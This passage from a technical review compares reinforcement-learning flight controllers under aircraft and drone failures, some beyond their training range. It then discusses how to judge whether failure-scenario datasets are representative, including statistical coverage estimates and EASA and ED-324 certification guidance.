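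Every policy kept the aircraft stable. The average peak error was nearly the same at every stuck position, so the new positions were no harder than the trained ones. One likely reason is that the correct response to a stuck surface changes almost linearly with its position. A rudder stuck at 37.5% produces roughly 1.5 times as much unwanted yaw as one stuck at 25%, and needs about 1.5 times the correction. Linear interpolation therefore gives nearly the right command. It did not for the weak elevator, where the correct angle was 3/k.

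The designs differed more in their worst flights. With the plain network, which receives the six fault numbers as extra inputs, the aircraft strayed up to 36.83 metres from the path after a rudder failure. With the hypernetwork policies, which use those numbers to adjust the main network's internal calculations, it strayed at most about 22 metres. All the controllers received the true fault numbers throughout, so one that had to rely on estimates could do worse.

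### Beyond the trained range

In *MAVEN*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained policies to fly a quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) through a series of waypoints as fast as possible. During training, one rotor had lost 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50% of its maximum thrust. The tests used 100 random courses of five waypoints each, at losses of 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60%.

The study compared three kinds of policy with the same main network. The first was trained only on the healthy drone. The second was trained with domain randomization over losses from 0 to 50%. The third, the study's own, added an encoder, a smaller network that turns recent flight data into six numbers describing how the drone is behaving. The weights of both networks are fixed in flight, and only the six numbers change.

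| Thrust lost by one rotor | Trained on healthy drone | Domain randomization | With encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 69% success | above 96% | nearly 100% |
| 45% | 11% | above 96% | nearly 100% |
| 60% (beyond training) | 0% | 31% | above 70% |

The randomized policy received the drone's velocity and attitude, the next two waypoints and its own previous command. These inputs gave it very little evidence about the size of a fault, so it had to fly a 10% loss and a 50% loss in much the same way. This worked throughout the trained range but failed soon beyond it. The encoder could keep adjusting its description as the drone responded more weakly than usual. Zhou and colleagues also trained an alternative encoder by an older method, and it did well at 60% too, though its flights were slower. The benefit therefore seems to come more from inferring the fault at all than from the particular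 encoder.

They also flew a real drone with one propeller replaced by a smaller one. They tried three smaller propellers, which at hovering thrust reduced that rotor's thrust by about 30, 45 and 70%. The drone flew a 5-waypoint course and a 13-waypoint course with each, and completed all six flights with only a slight loss of agility at 70%. The researchers moved the small propeller to a different rotor between sets of flights, so the policy could not have relied on one familiar position.

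These flights are valuable because they test a real fault, a small propeller, rather than a simulated one, but there are few of them. A motion-capture system supplied the position and attitude, which a drone outdoors would have to estimate. The small propeller was in place before take-off, so the policy never had to handle a sudden loss at speed. Zhou and colleagues report no hardware flights with the randomized policy, so the size of the encoder's advantage is known only from simulation.

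In a separate experiment, the researchers attached magnets to the real drone while it hovered, raising its mass from 330 grams to 440 and then 550. A single policy flew the same course at each mass. At 550 grams it took 3.52 seconds, compared with 3.47 in simulation. That mass is 67% above the drone's normal mass but only 10% above the heaviest in training, so this is a milder test of extrapolation than it sounds.

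### Faults that behave differently

A fault can stay close to the trained range and still behave in a new way. Marquis and Farhood tested this with a fault they call flutter, in which a control surface jumped between stuck positions for one to ten seconds. It held each position for 0.2 to 1 second, and each differed from a central value by at most 20% of the surface's full travel. In training, a surface had stuck at most once per flight and then stayed where it was.

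| Policy | Worst error, rudder stuck | Worst error, rudder fluttering | Worst error, aileron stuck | Worst error, aileron fluttering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 36.83 m | 159.91 m | 20.71 m | 34.29 m |
| Hypernetwork that rescales units | 21.34 m | 26.73 m | 18.87 m | 23.99 m |
| Hypernetwork that changes weights | 21.55 m | 29.91 m | 19.98 m | 20.10 m |

During rudder flutter, the plain network's peak error averaged 79 metres, compared with about 19 and 20 metres for the hypernetworks, so its 159.91-metre error was not an isolated failure. In its worst flight, it banked and pitched too steeply and climbed nearly 40 metres above the path. In the same conditions, the hypernetwork policy used the ailerons much more strongly, partly replacing the rudder with the yaw that rolling produces. In another flutter flight, however, the plain network returned to the path once the rudder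 worked again.

Every policy received the surface's current position at each step, even during flutter, so the plain network responded badly despite having correct information. Marquis and Farhood conclude that it had overfitted to constant faults. The test also involved some ordinary extrapolation, because a central value of 50% with a swing of 20% takes the surface to 70% of its travel, well past the trained limit. The results don't separate the effect of the extra travel from that of the rapid changes.

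The results also don't settle why rudder faults were so much harder to handle than aileron faults. Aileron faults came up twice as often in training, and Marquis and Farhood suspect this extra exposure helped. But an aileron also has a partner on the other wing that can take over much of its work, while this aircraft has only one rudder. Training again with equal numbers of aileron and rudder faults would help tell these explanations apart.

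The hypernetworks' success depended heavily on design details. The version that changes weights does so by summing learned patterns in amounts that depend on the fault. It worked well with 64 patterns but became unstable with 48, when its peak error during rudder flutter exceeded 150 metres, about as bad as the plain network at its worst.

The results also depended on the critic, a second network that many reinforcement-learning algorithms train alongside the policy. The critic predicts the total reward still to come, and the algorithm encourages actions that turn out better than predicted. Letting the fault description adjust the critic as well as the policy roughly halved the errors of the hypernetwork that rescales units. Without this, the policy's average error with a stuck rudder was 5.33 metres, worse than the plain network's 4.29. The same change made the version with 16 weight patterns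 much worse. The table compares the best policy of each type, so a designer who trained a hypernetwork only once might not get these results.

Marquis and Farhood also calculated a Lipschitz bound, like the one in the previous section, on how sharply each hypernetwork's output could change with the fault numbers. As the number of patterns rose from 8 to 64, the bound fell from 28.4 to 3.7, and the average peak error during rudder flutter fell from 61 metres to 20. This may be because an oversensitive network changes its behaviour too violently each time the rudder jumps. However, the evidence comes from only four networks, which also differed in how many patterns they could combine.

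#### A fault that starts halfway through

In *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL*, Castan and Olivarez-Mendez (2026) changed when the fault began. They simulated a floating robot that moves in two dimensions, with eight thrusters and a spinning wheel to turn it. In training, up to four thrusters were weak, dead or stuck partly open from the start of a run. The robot had to get within 5 centimetres of a target and stay there for 50 steps.

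A thruster in this study could be anything from slightly weak to completely dead. During training, the critic received the true faults, but the policy got no direct information about them. Engineers discard the critic after training, so it can use this information even if the real robot will never have it. When a run goes badly, the critic can attribute some of the low score to dead thrusters, which gives the algorithm a clearer signal about whether the policy's actions were sensible in the circumstances.

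With four faulty thrusters from the start, a policy with a memory and an informed critic succeeded in 70.2% of runs, compared with 4.8% for a baseline and 82.4% for a policy that received the true faults in operation. The training set included the same types and numbers of faults, so these results don't show how the policies handle unfamiliar ones. A further test added a condition not seen in training, with the robot starting healthy and four thrusters failing at step 100 of 400. The policy with memory then succeeded in 64.7% of runs, only 5.5 percentage points fewer.

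A policy without memory lost almost the same amount, falling from 66.4% to 61.0%, so this result doesn't demonstrate rapid adaptation. That policy can't compare the robot's behaviour before and after the failure, so it must have learned a single way of moving that works tolerably under most combinations of faults. The policy that received the true faults also lost 6.9 points, which suggests that the late failure made the task harder. A design that processed the last 32 observations lost 15.2 points, which Castan and Olivarez-Mendez attribute to the time it needed to fill its history with data from after the failure.

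The paper defines the 4.8% baseline as trained without failures, but elsewhere treats its poor score as evidence that training on failures isn't enough. The paper's other results support that claim better. Four policies with memory were trained on the same failures without an informed critic, and the best reached 4.0%.

#### The same fault on another drone

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation*, tested a controller on a kind of fault included in its training, but varied the vehicle. The controller used a transformer, a type of network suited to sequences, to infer the drone's condition from the last second of flight. With one weakened motor, it succeeded in 95 of 100 simulated flights on the small quadrotor used in training, 91 on a larger, heavier model and 96 on a lighter one. An older method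 of inferring the condition succeeded in 86, 85 and 87 flights respectively, and a conventional controller in between 45 and 55.

(The size of the fault is unclear: the table of results gives a 30% loss of thrust, while the listed test range is 10 to 20%.)

The older method's inferred description was about 50 times further from the true one, but its success rate was less than ten percentage points lower. Both methods used the same controller, which apparently did well enough with a poor description when the fault was fairly mild.

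### Controllers that never trained on a failure

The most extreme test is to train a controller without any failures. In *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*, Dally and van Kampen (2022) trained one on a detailed simulation of an undamaged Cessna Citation business jet, always starting at the same altitude and speed. One policy chose a pitch angle to reach the desired altitude, and another moved the elevator, ailerons and rudder. A separate automatic throttle held the speed. Dally and van Kampen then introduced six failures during climbs, turns and descents.

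The aircraft remained stable in all six cases. In an extra experiment, the lower-level policy was retrained on each failure, and the new version flew a later part of the simulation.

| Failure | Trained only on the healthy aircraft | Trained on the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rudder jammed at 15° | Lasting errors of about 15° in roll and 5° in pitch | Roll and pitch close to normal |
| Ailerons lose 70% of their effect | Nearly normal | Similar, with a slower roll and some oscillation in pitch |
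| Elevator limited to 2.5° each way | Followed commands well, at about half the normal peak pitch rate | Large pitch error, and double the normal altitude error |
| Part of the horizontal tail lost | Large pitch and altitude errors | Similar strategy, with most targets followed well |
| Ice on the wings | 20 m altitude error, speed 13% lower | Larger altitude error |
| Heavy cargo slides backwards | Lasting pitch error, large altitude error in descent | Most of the pitch error gone, but sudden upward pitching |

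The form of a controller's commands partly explains how it can handle a weak tail it has never flown with. A hundred times a second, the policy chooses a small change to the current position of each surface. If the nose is still too low, it can keep adding elevator until the aircraft responds. With 30% of the elevator's effect left, the same response needs 1/0.3, or about 3.3 times, the usual deflection. After the tail damage, the controller roughly quadrupled the deflection without identifying the damage.

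After the cargo moved, the aircraft needed an unusual downward elevator setting to stay balanced. Dally and van Kampen suggest that the policy had encountered such settings only in steep dives and tended not to hold them. Its inputs included the error in pitch but not the pitch angle, so they didn't show that the aircraft was not in a dive.

The simulated tail damage was also a fairly easy test. It reduced the elevator's effects and the natural damping in pitch by 70%, but the aircraft stayed symmetrical and pitching still didn't cause a roll. The damage therefore differed from a weak elevator mainly in degree, and the results provide little evidence about wing loss of the kind Nguyen modelled, where raising the nose uses up the remaining aileron travel. Each failure was simulated at only one severity and with perfect sensors. A separate test included noise and gusts, but it used the healthy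 aircraft.

In *Towards Intelligent Fault-Tolerant Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft*, Zongo and Li repeated the exercise on the same Citation model with two other training methods. Their most accurate controller, also trained only on the healthy aircraft, kept its average error at or below 2.7% of the range of its targets in almost all tests. With a weakened elevator, its error rose from 2.19% to 2.84%, while that of a smoother, more cautious controller rose from 5.35% to 10.81%. The jammed rudder was again the hardest failure to handle.

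Zongo and Li also gave their controllers extra help in flight, including a fault detector for one and a library of trained policies for the other. The controllers did about as well in these tests without that help, so for such failures a more complicated system could add little to a good feedback policy.

*Quadrotor Morpho-Transition*, a 2025 comparison of learned and model-based control, reports a similar result for rotor faults. In simulation, the four rotors produced 80, 90, 85 and 110% of their normal thrust. The learned policy had not been trained on such a fault but still recovered from considerable pushes, although from a smaller range than with healthy rotors. A model-based controller that assumed normal thrust failed almost every test. The comparison is somewhat unfair to that controller, since updating its model with an estimate of the fault would probably have improved its performance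 considerably.

### When training on failures makes control worse

Dally and van Kampen report that training on the failure gave the same or worse control in five of their six cases. This is possible because training doesn't necessarily find the best policy for a damaged aircraft, which would control that aircraft at least as well as a policy made for a healthy one.

Let J be a policy's score on the damaged aircraft. Call the policy trained on the healthy aircraft H, the one trained on the damage D, and the best possible one B. The retrained policy is worse than the original whenever

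J(B) − J(D) > J(B) − J(H)

The left side is how far training on the damage fell short, and the right side is how much room the original policy left for improvement. When the original already copes well, even a small shortfall in training is enough to make the new policy worse. The results fit this fairly well. The ailerons left almost nothing to gain and retraining didn't help, while the jammed rudder left large errors and retraining removed most of them. (For the rudder case, Dally and van Kampen also stopped asking the controller to use the rudder or correct the sideslip, which made the task simpler.)

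The shortfall was probably large, because training was unreliable even on the healthy aircraft. Only 26% of the 27 attempts produced a controller with an average error below 5%. At that rate, training five controllers would still leave about a 22% chance that none was good. A damaged aircraft is harder to learn on because, when the elevator has little effect, the policy's trial movements change the result less and the algorithm has less to learn from. After training with the restricted elevator, the policy still spent more than ten seconds commanding positions that the elevator couldn't reach.

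The two versions also flew different parts of the simulated flight, so the comparison is approximate. Still, it shows that a poor result after training on a failure is weak evidence that the failure can't be handled.

Training on many failures can cause a different problem. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) describes a policy for simulated robots that was trained with faults in 80% of its runs, including weak or delayed actuators, extra mass and altered friction. Its average performance improved, but under some of the tested faults it did worse than a policy trained without any, even though the test faults came from the same ranges as the training ones. Learning to tolerate many faults had apparently made it less responsive to particular ones.

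#### One failure in seven

Giral, Gómez and colleagues (2024) show this trade-off most clearly in *Transformer-Based Fault-Tolerant Control for Fixed-Wing UAVs*. They tested seven failures on a simulated uncrewed aircraft, with 100 flights for each. They trained one policy on the unchanged aircraft and another with random changes to its aerodynamics, weight and balance. Their transformer learned from recorded flights by an expert policy that was given the true changes, and it used the last six seconds of flight to adjust its behaviour. The scores below are penalties, so closer to zero is better.

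| Condition | No changes in training | Random changes | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | −206 | −233 | −125 |
| Jammed rudder | −412 | −409 | −398 |
| Weakened aileron | −409 | −399 | −152 |
| Restricted elevator | −302 | −302 | −220 |
| Landing gear deployed | −270 | −307 | −216 |
| Shifted centre of gravity | −273 | −349 | −143 |
| Damaged tail | −349 | −430 | −202 |
| Damaged wing | −1,395 (100% crashed) | −379 (9% crashed) | −319 (4% crashed) |

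None of these policies crashed in the first six failures. The policy trained without any changes scored about the same as the randomized one in three of them and better in the other three. With a broken wing, however, it crashed in every flight. Someone who had tested only the first six failures might reasonably have concluded that randomized training was a waste of effort.

The wing damage was a different sort of change, producing a constant rolling tendency and halving the effect of the ailerons. It also reversed the sign of two coefficients, so sideslip and yaw tended to roll the aircraft the opposite way from normal. A policy that had learned to anticipate the normal roll would make the problem worse.

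Random training never reversed those signs either, since it only multiplied the two coefficients by numbers between 0.5 and 3. But it did include constant rolling tendencies and weak ailerons. Perhaps that was enough, because the ailerons still worked in the right direction and the policy could correct the bank angle as it changed. This is a guess, as the experiment doesn't show which part of the damage caused the crashes. The model also leaves out the link between angle of attack and roll, which was the most dangerous effect of the damage to Nguyen's airliner, so crash rates with real wing damage may be higher than 9% and 4%.

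With only 100 flights each, the gap between 9% and 4% could easily be chance. The transformer's advantage in following its targets is more convincing, especially with a weakened aileron. But its average altitude error rose from 63 feet on the healthy aircraft to 177 feet with the damaged wing. A conventional autopilot crashed in 92% of the flights with wing damage.

Giral and colleagues based their test failures partly on Dally and van Kampen's, and Zongo and Li used a very similar list. Any agreement between the three studies therefore applies only to a small family of failures, most of which a policy can handle by doing more of what it already does.

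### What decides the outcome

The first limit is physical. A controller can only use the control authority that the failure leaves behind. For Zhou and colleagues' drone this is easy to estimate. To hover level without turning, all four rotors must push equally hard, so the weakest one sets the limit. The healthy rotors can together lift 3.5 times the drone's weight. If one rotor loses a fraction ℓ of its thrust, the most that the four can lift in balance is

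3.5 × (1 − ℓ) times the weight

At a 50% loss, the worst in training, the drone's lift is limited to 1.75 times its weight. At 60% the limit is 1.4. The extra ten points remove nearly half of the lift available beyond what hovering needs, so the 60% test was a bigger step than it appears. At 70% the limit is 1.05, barely enough to stay up. The real drone still flew fast courses with that loss, possibly because it spun about its vertical axis as it flew. When a quadrotor is allowed to spin this way, only opposite rotors have to match, and the limit at 70% rises to about 2.3. The loss at full throttle may also have differed from the 70% at hovering thrust.

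Limited control authority can't explain all the failures. At a 30% loss, the drone could still lift 2.45 times its weight while staying balanced, which was enough to complete the courses, but the policy trained on the healthy drone used that lift poorly and failed on 31% of them.

Much depends on whether the policy already has the response that the failure requires. A weak aileron, a damaged tail and a restricted elevator mostly require familiar commands, made larger or held for longer, and policies trained without failures handled them well. A jammed rudder requires the other surfaces to hold an unusual position indefinitely, and those policies kept the aircraft flying, but with large errors. The damaged wing reversed some of the aircraft's normal reactions, and the policy whose training included no changes lost the aircraft on every flight. This ordering has little to do with how severe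 the failures sound; losing 70% of the ailerons' effect, for example, hardly affected the Citation.

The remaining factor is information about the fault, which helps much more when the fault is severe. At losses up to 45%, the drone policy with an encoder and the randomized one both succeeded almost every time. At 60%, the policy with the encoder succeeded about 40 percentage points more often. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez found the same pattern when they gave all four faulty thrusters the same type of fault. With partly weakened thrusters, the policy that received the true faults succeeded in 98.8% of runs and the one without that information in 96.2%. With dead thrusters, the figures were 80.1% and 52.2%.

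Information about a failure seems to matter most when little control authority remains. A vehicle with plenty of spare thrust or aileron travel can correct a clumsy response later, so a policy can work with only a rough idea of what has failed. When there is almost nothing to spare, the first response has to be nearly right. Tests with mild faults can therefore make a fault estimator look unnecessary, as Zongo and Li's did, but they don't cover the failures for which an aircraft would need one. Even correct information is useful only if the policy has learned how to use it. Marquis and Farhood's plain network received the rudder's exact position 25 times a second and still flew 160 metres off course.

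## When is a set of failure scenarios representative, and how can that be checked?

Giral and colleagues would have had little reason to train with random changes if their test failures had not included a damaged wing. Any result about a fault-tolerant controller similarly depends on which failures the testers chose, so engineers need a way to judge that choice.

### Coverage, frequency and missing variables

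"Representative" can mean several things. One is coverage, which is how much of a defined space the scenarios reach. If engineers describe a jammed rudder by its angle and the moment it jams, they can divide both ranges into intervals and count how many of the resulting cells contain a simulated flight. Another is frequency, which is whether each failure has the same share of the set as it has of real failures. A set can fill every cell and still contain ten severe jams for each mild one, even though mild jams are ten times as common in reality.

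Covering the space of scenarios helps little if the description of each scenario leaves out a variable that affects the outcome. Engineers could have filled every cell of the space defined by the F-15 network's eight inputs without noticing that their data described the wrong engine nozzles, because nozzle shape wasn't one of the eight.

In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace Systems*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) define a representative dataset as a subset that accurately reflects a population's characteristics and "the relative proportions of those characteristics". They consider a dataset complete if it has enough data across all the valid combinations of characteristics. They call this internal completeness, because it assumes that someone has already identified every relevant characteristic. A dataset can therefore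 be judged representative and complete even though it omits a relevant characteristic that no one identified.

### How the wrong mix hides a risk

Suppose a controller has to deal with four types of failure. Its overall loss rate is

R = Σ pᵢ·Lᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of failures that are of type i, and Lᵢ is the fraction of those in which the controller loses the aircraft. Engineers test it with mostly A and B, a few of C and none of D.

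| Failure type | Loss rate | Share of test | Adds to test result | Share in operation | Adds to real loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 45% | 0.45% | 30% | 0.3% |
| B | 1% | 45% | 0.45% | 30% | 0.3% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 1.0% | 30% | 3.0% |
| D | 60% | 0% | 0 | 10% | 6.0% |
| Total | | | 1.9% | | 9.6% |

The engineers expect to lose about one aircraft in 53 failures and actually lose one in ten.

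If they know the operating mix, they can correct part of the estimate without flying again by multiplying each type's contribution by its share in operation divided by its share of the test. This ratio is 3 for C, so its 1.0% becomes 3.0%. The ratio for A and B is two-thirds. The corrected total for these three types is 3.6%. This method can't correct for D, because the test has no D results to multiply. D could add anything from 0 to 10 points, so the real rate lies between 3.6% and 13.6%. The test was too optimistic by 7.7 points, of which 1.7 came from the wrong proportions and 6 from the missing type.

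A test doesn't have to copy the operating mix, then, as long as it includes every type and engineers reweight the results. Copying the mix isn't even the most efficient design. For a fixed number of flights, the estimate is most precise when each type's share is proportional to pᵢ·√(Lᵢ(1 − Lᵢ)), which here gives 15% each to A and B, 45% to C and 25% to D. A thousand flights divided this way are worth about 1,440 in the operating mix. (Nobody knows the loss rates at the start, so engineers would need a small first batch to estimate them.)

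The operating mix is usually the weak point. If D's 10% came from 3 failures in 30 records, its true share could plausibly be from 2% to 27%. D alone would then add between about 1 and 16 percentage points to the loss rate, and more simulated flights would not narrow that range.

### Why training can use a different mix

A simulator that copied real failure frequencies would train a policy poorly. If one flight in 10,000 has a failure and one failure in ten is of type D, the policy would see type D once in 100,000 flights. Engineers therefore raise the share of rare, severe failures until the policy has enough examples. Agogino and colleagues make a similar point about classifiers. A dataset with equal numbers of examples from common and rare classes is biased relative to the real world, but this bias is useful because it makes the model less likely to always predict the common class.

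Oversampling a failure leads to false alarms when other conditions produce the same symptoms. Suppose the rudder sticks in one flight in 10,000. A stuck rudder causes a certain twitch in yaw in 90% of those flights, and gusts cause the same twitch in 1% of healthy flights. In operation, an aircraft that twitches this way has only a 0.9% chance of having a stuck rudder. In a training set where half the flights have a stuck rudder, the chance is 99%, so a policy trained on that set will respond to nearly every gust that causes the twitch as if the rudder had stuck.

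If the policy mistakes a healthy aircraft for a damaged one, the harm depends on how it responds. A little extra aileron is harmless, but a steep turn towards the nearest airport isn't. Engineers can reduce such mistakes by giving the policy a longer history of readings, or by weighting its training errors to better reflect how often each failure really occurs. They should at least know which mix of cases they trained on and why.

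### Checking a dataset against its description

Most available checks compare the data with a written description of the operating conditions. In its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024), EASA suggests dividing the space of operating parameters into small boxes and counting the data points in each. To check frequencies, it suggests statistical tests such as chi-square and Kolmogorov–Smirnov, which measure how plausibly a sample could have come from a stated distribution. Engineers can also reduce the data to two or three dimensions, plot it, and look for empty patches.

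Each of these checks can pass a bad dataset. For example, a set could have equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing losses, and equal numbers of small and large ones, but have every large loss on the right. Each parameter would look balanced when tested alone. Only counting combinations would show that the policy was never trained on a large loss on the left, and this quickly becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows.

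A statistical test also needs enough recorded failures to compare the test set against. If type D makes up a tenth of all failures, there is a 12% chance that a record of 20 real failures contains none of type D. A test set without D could then match the record, but the match would not show that the set is representative.

EASA lists getting reliable information about real distributions as one of the major difficulties in judging whether data are complete. It concludes that completeness has to be assessed case by case, with several methods and usually a great deal of expert judgement. It drew this conclusion from MLEAP, an EU-funded research project that ran from May 2022 to May 2024. According to EASA's slides on the project, its first task was the completeness and representativeness of data.

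Another check in the concept paper compares datasets, for example training data with test data. This can catch a careless split. But if both sets came from the same simulator, they will share its errors, and the comparison won't reveal them.

### Where the lists come from

Engineers have a few main sources for failure scenarios, and each leans in its own direction.

In a hazard analysis, specialists consider each of an aircraft's functions and parts and ask what would happen if it failed. This can identify failures that have never occurred and so appear in no archive. Agogino and colleagues recommend using the same techniques to build operating scenarios and vary their conditions. The result still depends on what the specialists can imagine, and it tends towards single failures because analysts can set aside combinations whose calculated probability is tiny.

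Accident records include failures that analysts missed, such as the loss of all three hydraulic systems on United Airlines Flight 232, but they overrepresent severe failures. In the example above, type D makes up 10% of the failures but 62.5% of the losses (6.0 out of 9.6), so someone who estimated frequencies from crashes alone would conclude that D was by far the most common type. A weak actuator that the autopilot corrected for may leave no report. Incident and maintenance records add some of these milder cases, but all these records describe aircraft already in service, and a new design can fail in ways that they don't include.

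Wind-tunnel tests give the best data on the kinds of damage that researchers choose to build. Shah's 22 cases were mostly holes and missing parts, which are practical to make and repeat. The tests don't measure how often each kind of damage, such as a lost wingtip, occurs.

Simulation can supply millions of cases, with whatever frequencies the engineer specifies. Engineers can also use it to search for failures. Agogino and colleagues describe adaptive stress testing, in which a learning algorithm alters the random inputs to a simulation until the system under test fails. This is useful because random testing can easily miss the weaknesses of a well-trained component, and because the search doesn't depend on the developers' assumptions about where those weaknesses lie. But the search can only vary what the simulator contains, and because it looks specifically for failures, the number it finds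 doesn't show how often they would happen.

Agogino and colleagues also warn that learning algorithms can exploit errors in a simulator, and so perform better in tests than in use. They want test data to include real-world samples as far as possible. EASA also prefers real test data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, such as at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope. This is sound advice for a network that recognises runways, but almost every test of a controller meant to survive structural damage would need synthetic data.

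Engineers can use the overlap between two lists of failures to estimate how many types both have missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked animals in the next. Suppose a hazard analysis lists 40 types of failure, the records contain 30, and 24 are in both. The analysts found 24 of the 30 types that happened, or 80%. If they found the same share of all types, there are 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are missing from both. The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, but they aren't, because analysts read accident reports. This inflates the overlap and makes the estimate of missing types too low.

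### Failures in combination

A list of single failures gives little information about two failures occurring at once. Twenty single faults make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs and 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 triples. At 100 simulated flights each, all the singles, pairs and triples require 135,000 flights, which is feasible. But faults also vary in severity. With five severities for each fault, there are 100 singles, 4,750 pairs and 142,500 triples, and the total rises to nearly 15 million flights. Varying the speed, the altitude or the order in which the faults occur would add more.

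Software testers shorten problems like this by switching on many options at once. With 20 on-off options, eight well-chosen runs are enough to include every possible pair of settings. This doesn't help with failures, because most of those runs would have around ten faults at the same time, and one could learn nothing about any particular pair from a crash.

The usual way to shorten the list is to discard improbable combinations, but this can exclude combinations that are much more likely than they appear because their faults share a cause. If three faults are independent and each occurs in one flight in 10,000, all three occur together in one flight in a trillion. If a single cause, such as ice or flying debris, produces all three once in a million flights, the combination is a million times more frequent. Ice on Flight 447's probes and the engine debris on Flight 232 were causes of this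 kind. A list of causes is therefore a better starting point for combinations than a list of parts. Safety engineers already look for shared causes, for example by checking which components are close enough together for one event to damage them all.

### Estimating how often new types will appear

Records can give some indication of how much they leave out. Suppose an operator has recorded 200 failures, and 12 of them are the only example of their type. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, puts the chance that the next failure will be of a new type at

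(records whose type appears only once) / (all records) = 12/200 = 6%

If we pick one of the 200 records at random and treat it as if it hadn't happened yet, its type will be missing from the other 199 exactly when the record is one of the 12.

The estimate assumes that past and future failures are independent draws from the same distribution. A new aircraft type, an ageing fleet, a change in maintenance or a bad batch of parts that causes a run of related failures would break that assumption. Unreported mild failures are missing from both numbers. Twelve is also a small count, so the estimate could easily be off by three percentage points or more.

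The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. If two of the 12 are a rudder jammed at 12 degrees and a rudder jammed at 19 degrees, an analyst could merge them into one type with two examples, and the estimate would fall to 5%. If the analyst records enough detail to make all 200 failures unique, the estimate is 100%. If all 200 count as one type, it is 0%. For a controller, it makes sense to group failures that need much the same response, because a new type is then a failure that needs a response the policy may not have learned.

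Failure types missing from the records can cause most of the losses even if they are rare. Suppose they make up 6% of failures, and the controller loses the aircraft in 60% of them but in only 2% of failures of known types. The new types then add 3.6 percentage points to the overall loss rate and the known types add 1.9, so the new types account for about two-thirds of the losses.

### What a clean test record proves

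When a controller survives every test flight, engineers can still put a limit on its loss rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no losses in n independent flights is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

95% upper limit ≈ 3/n

which statisticians call the rule of three. A thousand flights without a loss make a rate above 0.3% implausible.

Small samples give much weaker evidence. Zhou and colleagues' real drone completed all six flights with smaller propellers, but even if those flights had been independent trials of one fault, the exact formula would give an upper limit of 39% on the failure rate. A large set of tests can also include few flights with a particular fault. If only 20 of a thousand successful flights included type D, the upper limit on the failure rate for D is about 14%.

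Civil aviation rules generally require failures that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. If the faults that call for this controller occur once in 100,000 hours, the controller can lose the aircraft in at most about one case in 10,000. Simulating 30,000 failures without a loss would support the claim that it meets this limit, and that many are easy to run. But the result applies only to the distribution that the simulator sampled, and running 30 million more cases from the same simulator doesn't extend it to any other.

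Test trials may also fail to be independent. Running an identical simulation a thousand times amounts to one trial. Engineers can also spoil the result by testing, adjusting the controller and testing again. A controller with a true loss rate of 0.3% has a 5% chance of completing 1,000 flights without a loss, but if the engineers try 20 equally flawed versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. EASA notes that changing the data or the training after seeing the test results may invalidate the test set, and that the applicant may then need a new one.

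### What certification guidance asks for

Agogino and colleagues, Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper and a draft industry standard all begin with an operational design domain, a written description of the conditions in which a learned component has to work. Under Issue 02, applicants list the parameters that describe those conditions, with their ranges and the dependencies between them, and have specialists review the list. They then show that their data are complete and representative relative to the list, keep separate sets for training, validation and testing, and confirm that the system cannot learn in operation.

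Applicants largely decide how to satisfy these objectives. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) calls how to do so an open question, because EASA doesn't specify the tools and processes. Agogino and colleagues also don't say how much evidence would be enough.

EASA does ask for one figure that sounds as if it might settle the matter. Applicants have to provide a generalisation bound, which limits the gap between the error they measured in development and the error in operation. One formula that it gives is

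gap < √[(d·ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

where n is the number of training examples, d measures how flexible the network is, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With d = 10,000, a million examples and δ = 5%, the gap in an error rate could be as large as 23 percentage points. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose to use for neural networks. Even a tight one would assume that operation supplies inputs from the same distribution as the training data, which is the very thing in doubt after an unexpected failure.

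The rules are still changing. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems, and took comments until 12 August. Its formal rulemaking proposal, NPA 2025-07, dates from November 2025, and a second proposal is to connect it to existing aviation regulations. EASA explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, that the proposal would require data that "accurately represent the conditions under which the system will operate" and would not permit learning during certified operations. EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask applicants in early discussions whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions.

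EUROCAE and SAE International are writing the draft standard together, as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. According to Agogino and colleagues, the draft defines representative data as covering the domain's parameters and their ranges, with matching distributions. In August 2025 the committee had about 1,800 comments from a first ballot to work through and hoped to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). It missed that date, and EUROCAE now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

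None of this yet allows the most ambitious controllers into service. Aviation grades equipment by the harm its failure could do, from level A for catastrophic to level E for none. The first issue of the standard excludes levels A and B and covers only supervised learning with fixed weights. EASA's Issue 02 also excludes levels A and B for now. A network that an airliner needed to stay in the air after losing part of its tail would normally be level A. If the network had been trained by reinforcement learning, the first issue of the standard would exclude it for that reason too.

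*Final Report AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020) reports that a group including Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the FAA concluded that the first machine learning in commercial aviation would be limited to systems that finish learning during development. According to Agogino and colleagues, the same project defined representative data as data that cover the foreseeable ways of using the system. Limiting a manufacturer's duties to what is foreseeable is reasonable, but it leaves unforeseen failures outside the definition, so a manufacturer could fully meet the requirement without having considered them. Agogino and colleagues recognise this gap, and say that one cause of unfamiliar inputs is that designers left out parameters they should have included. They recommend more thorough modelling of the domain, which should make such omissions rarer but can't show that none remain.

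### Can any of this cover an unlisted failure?

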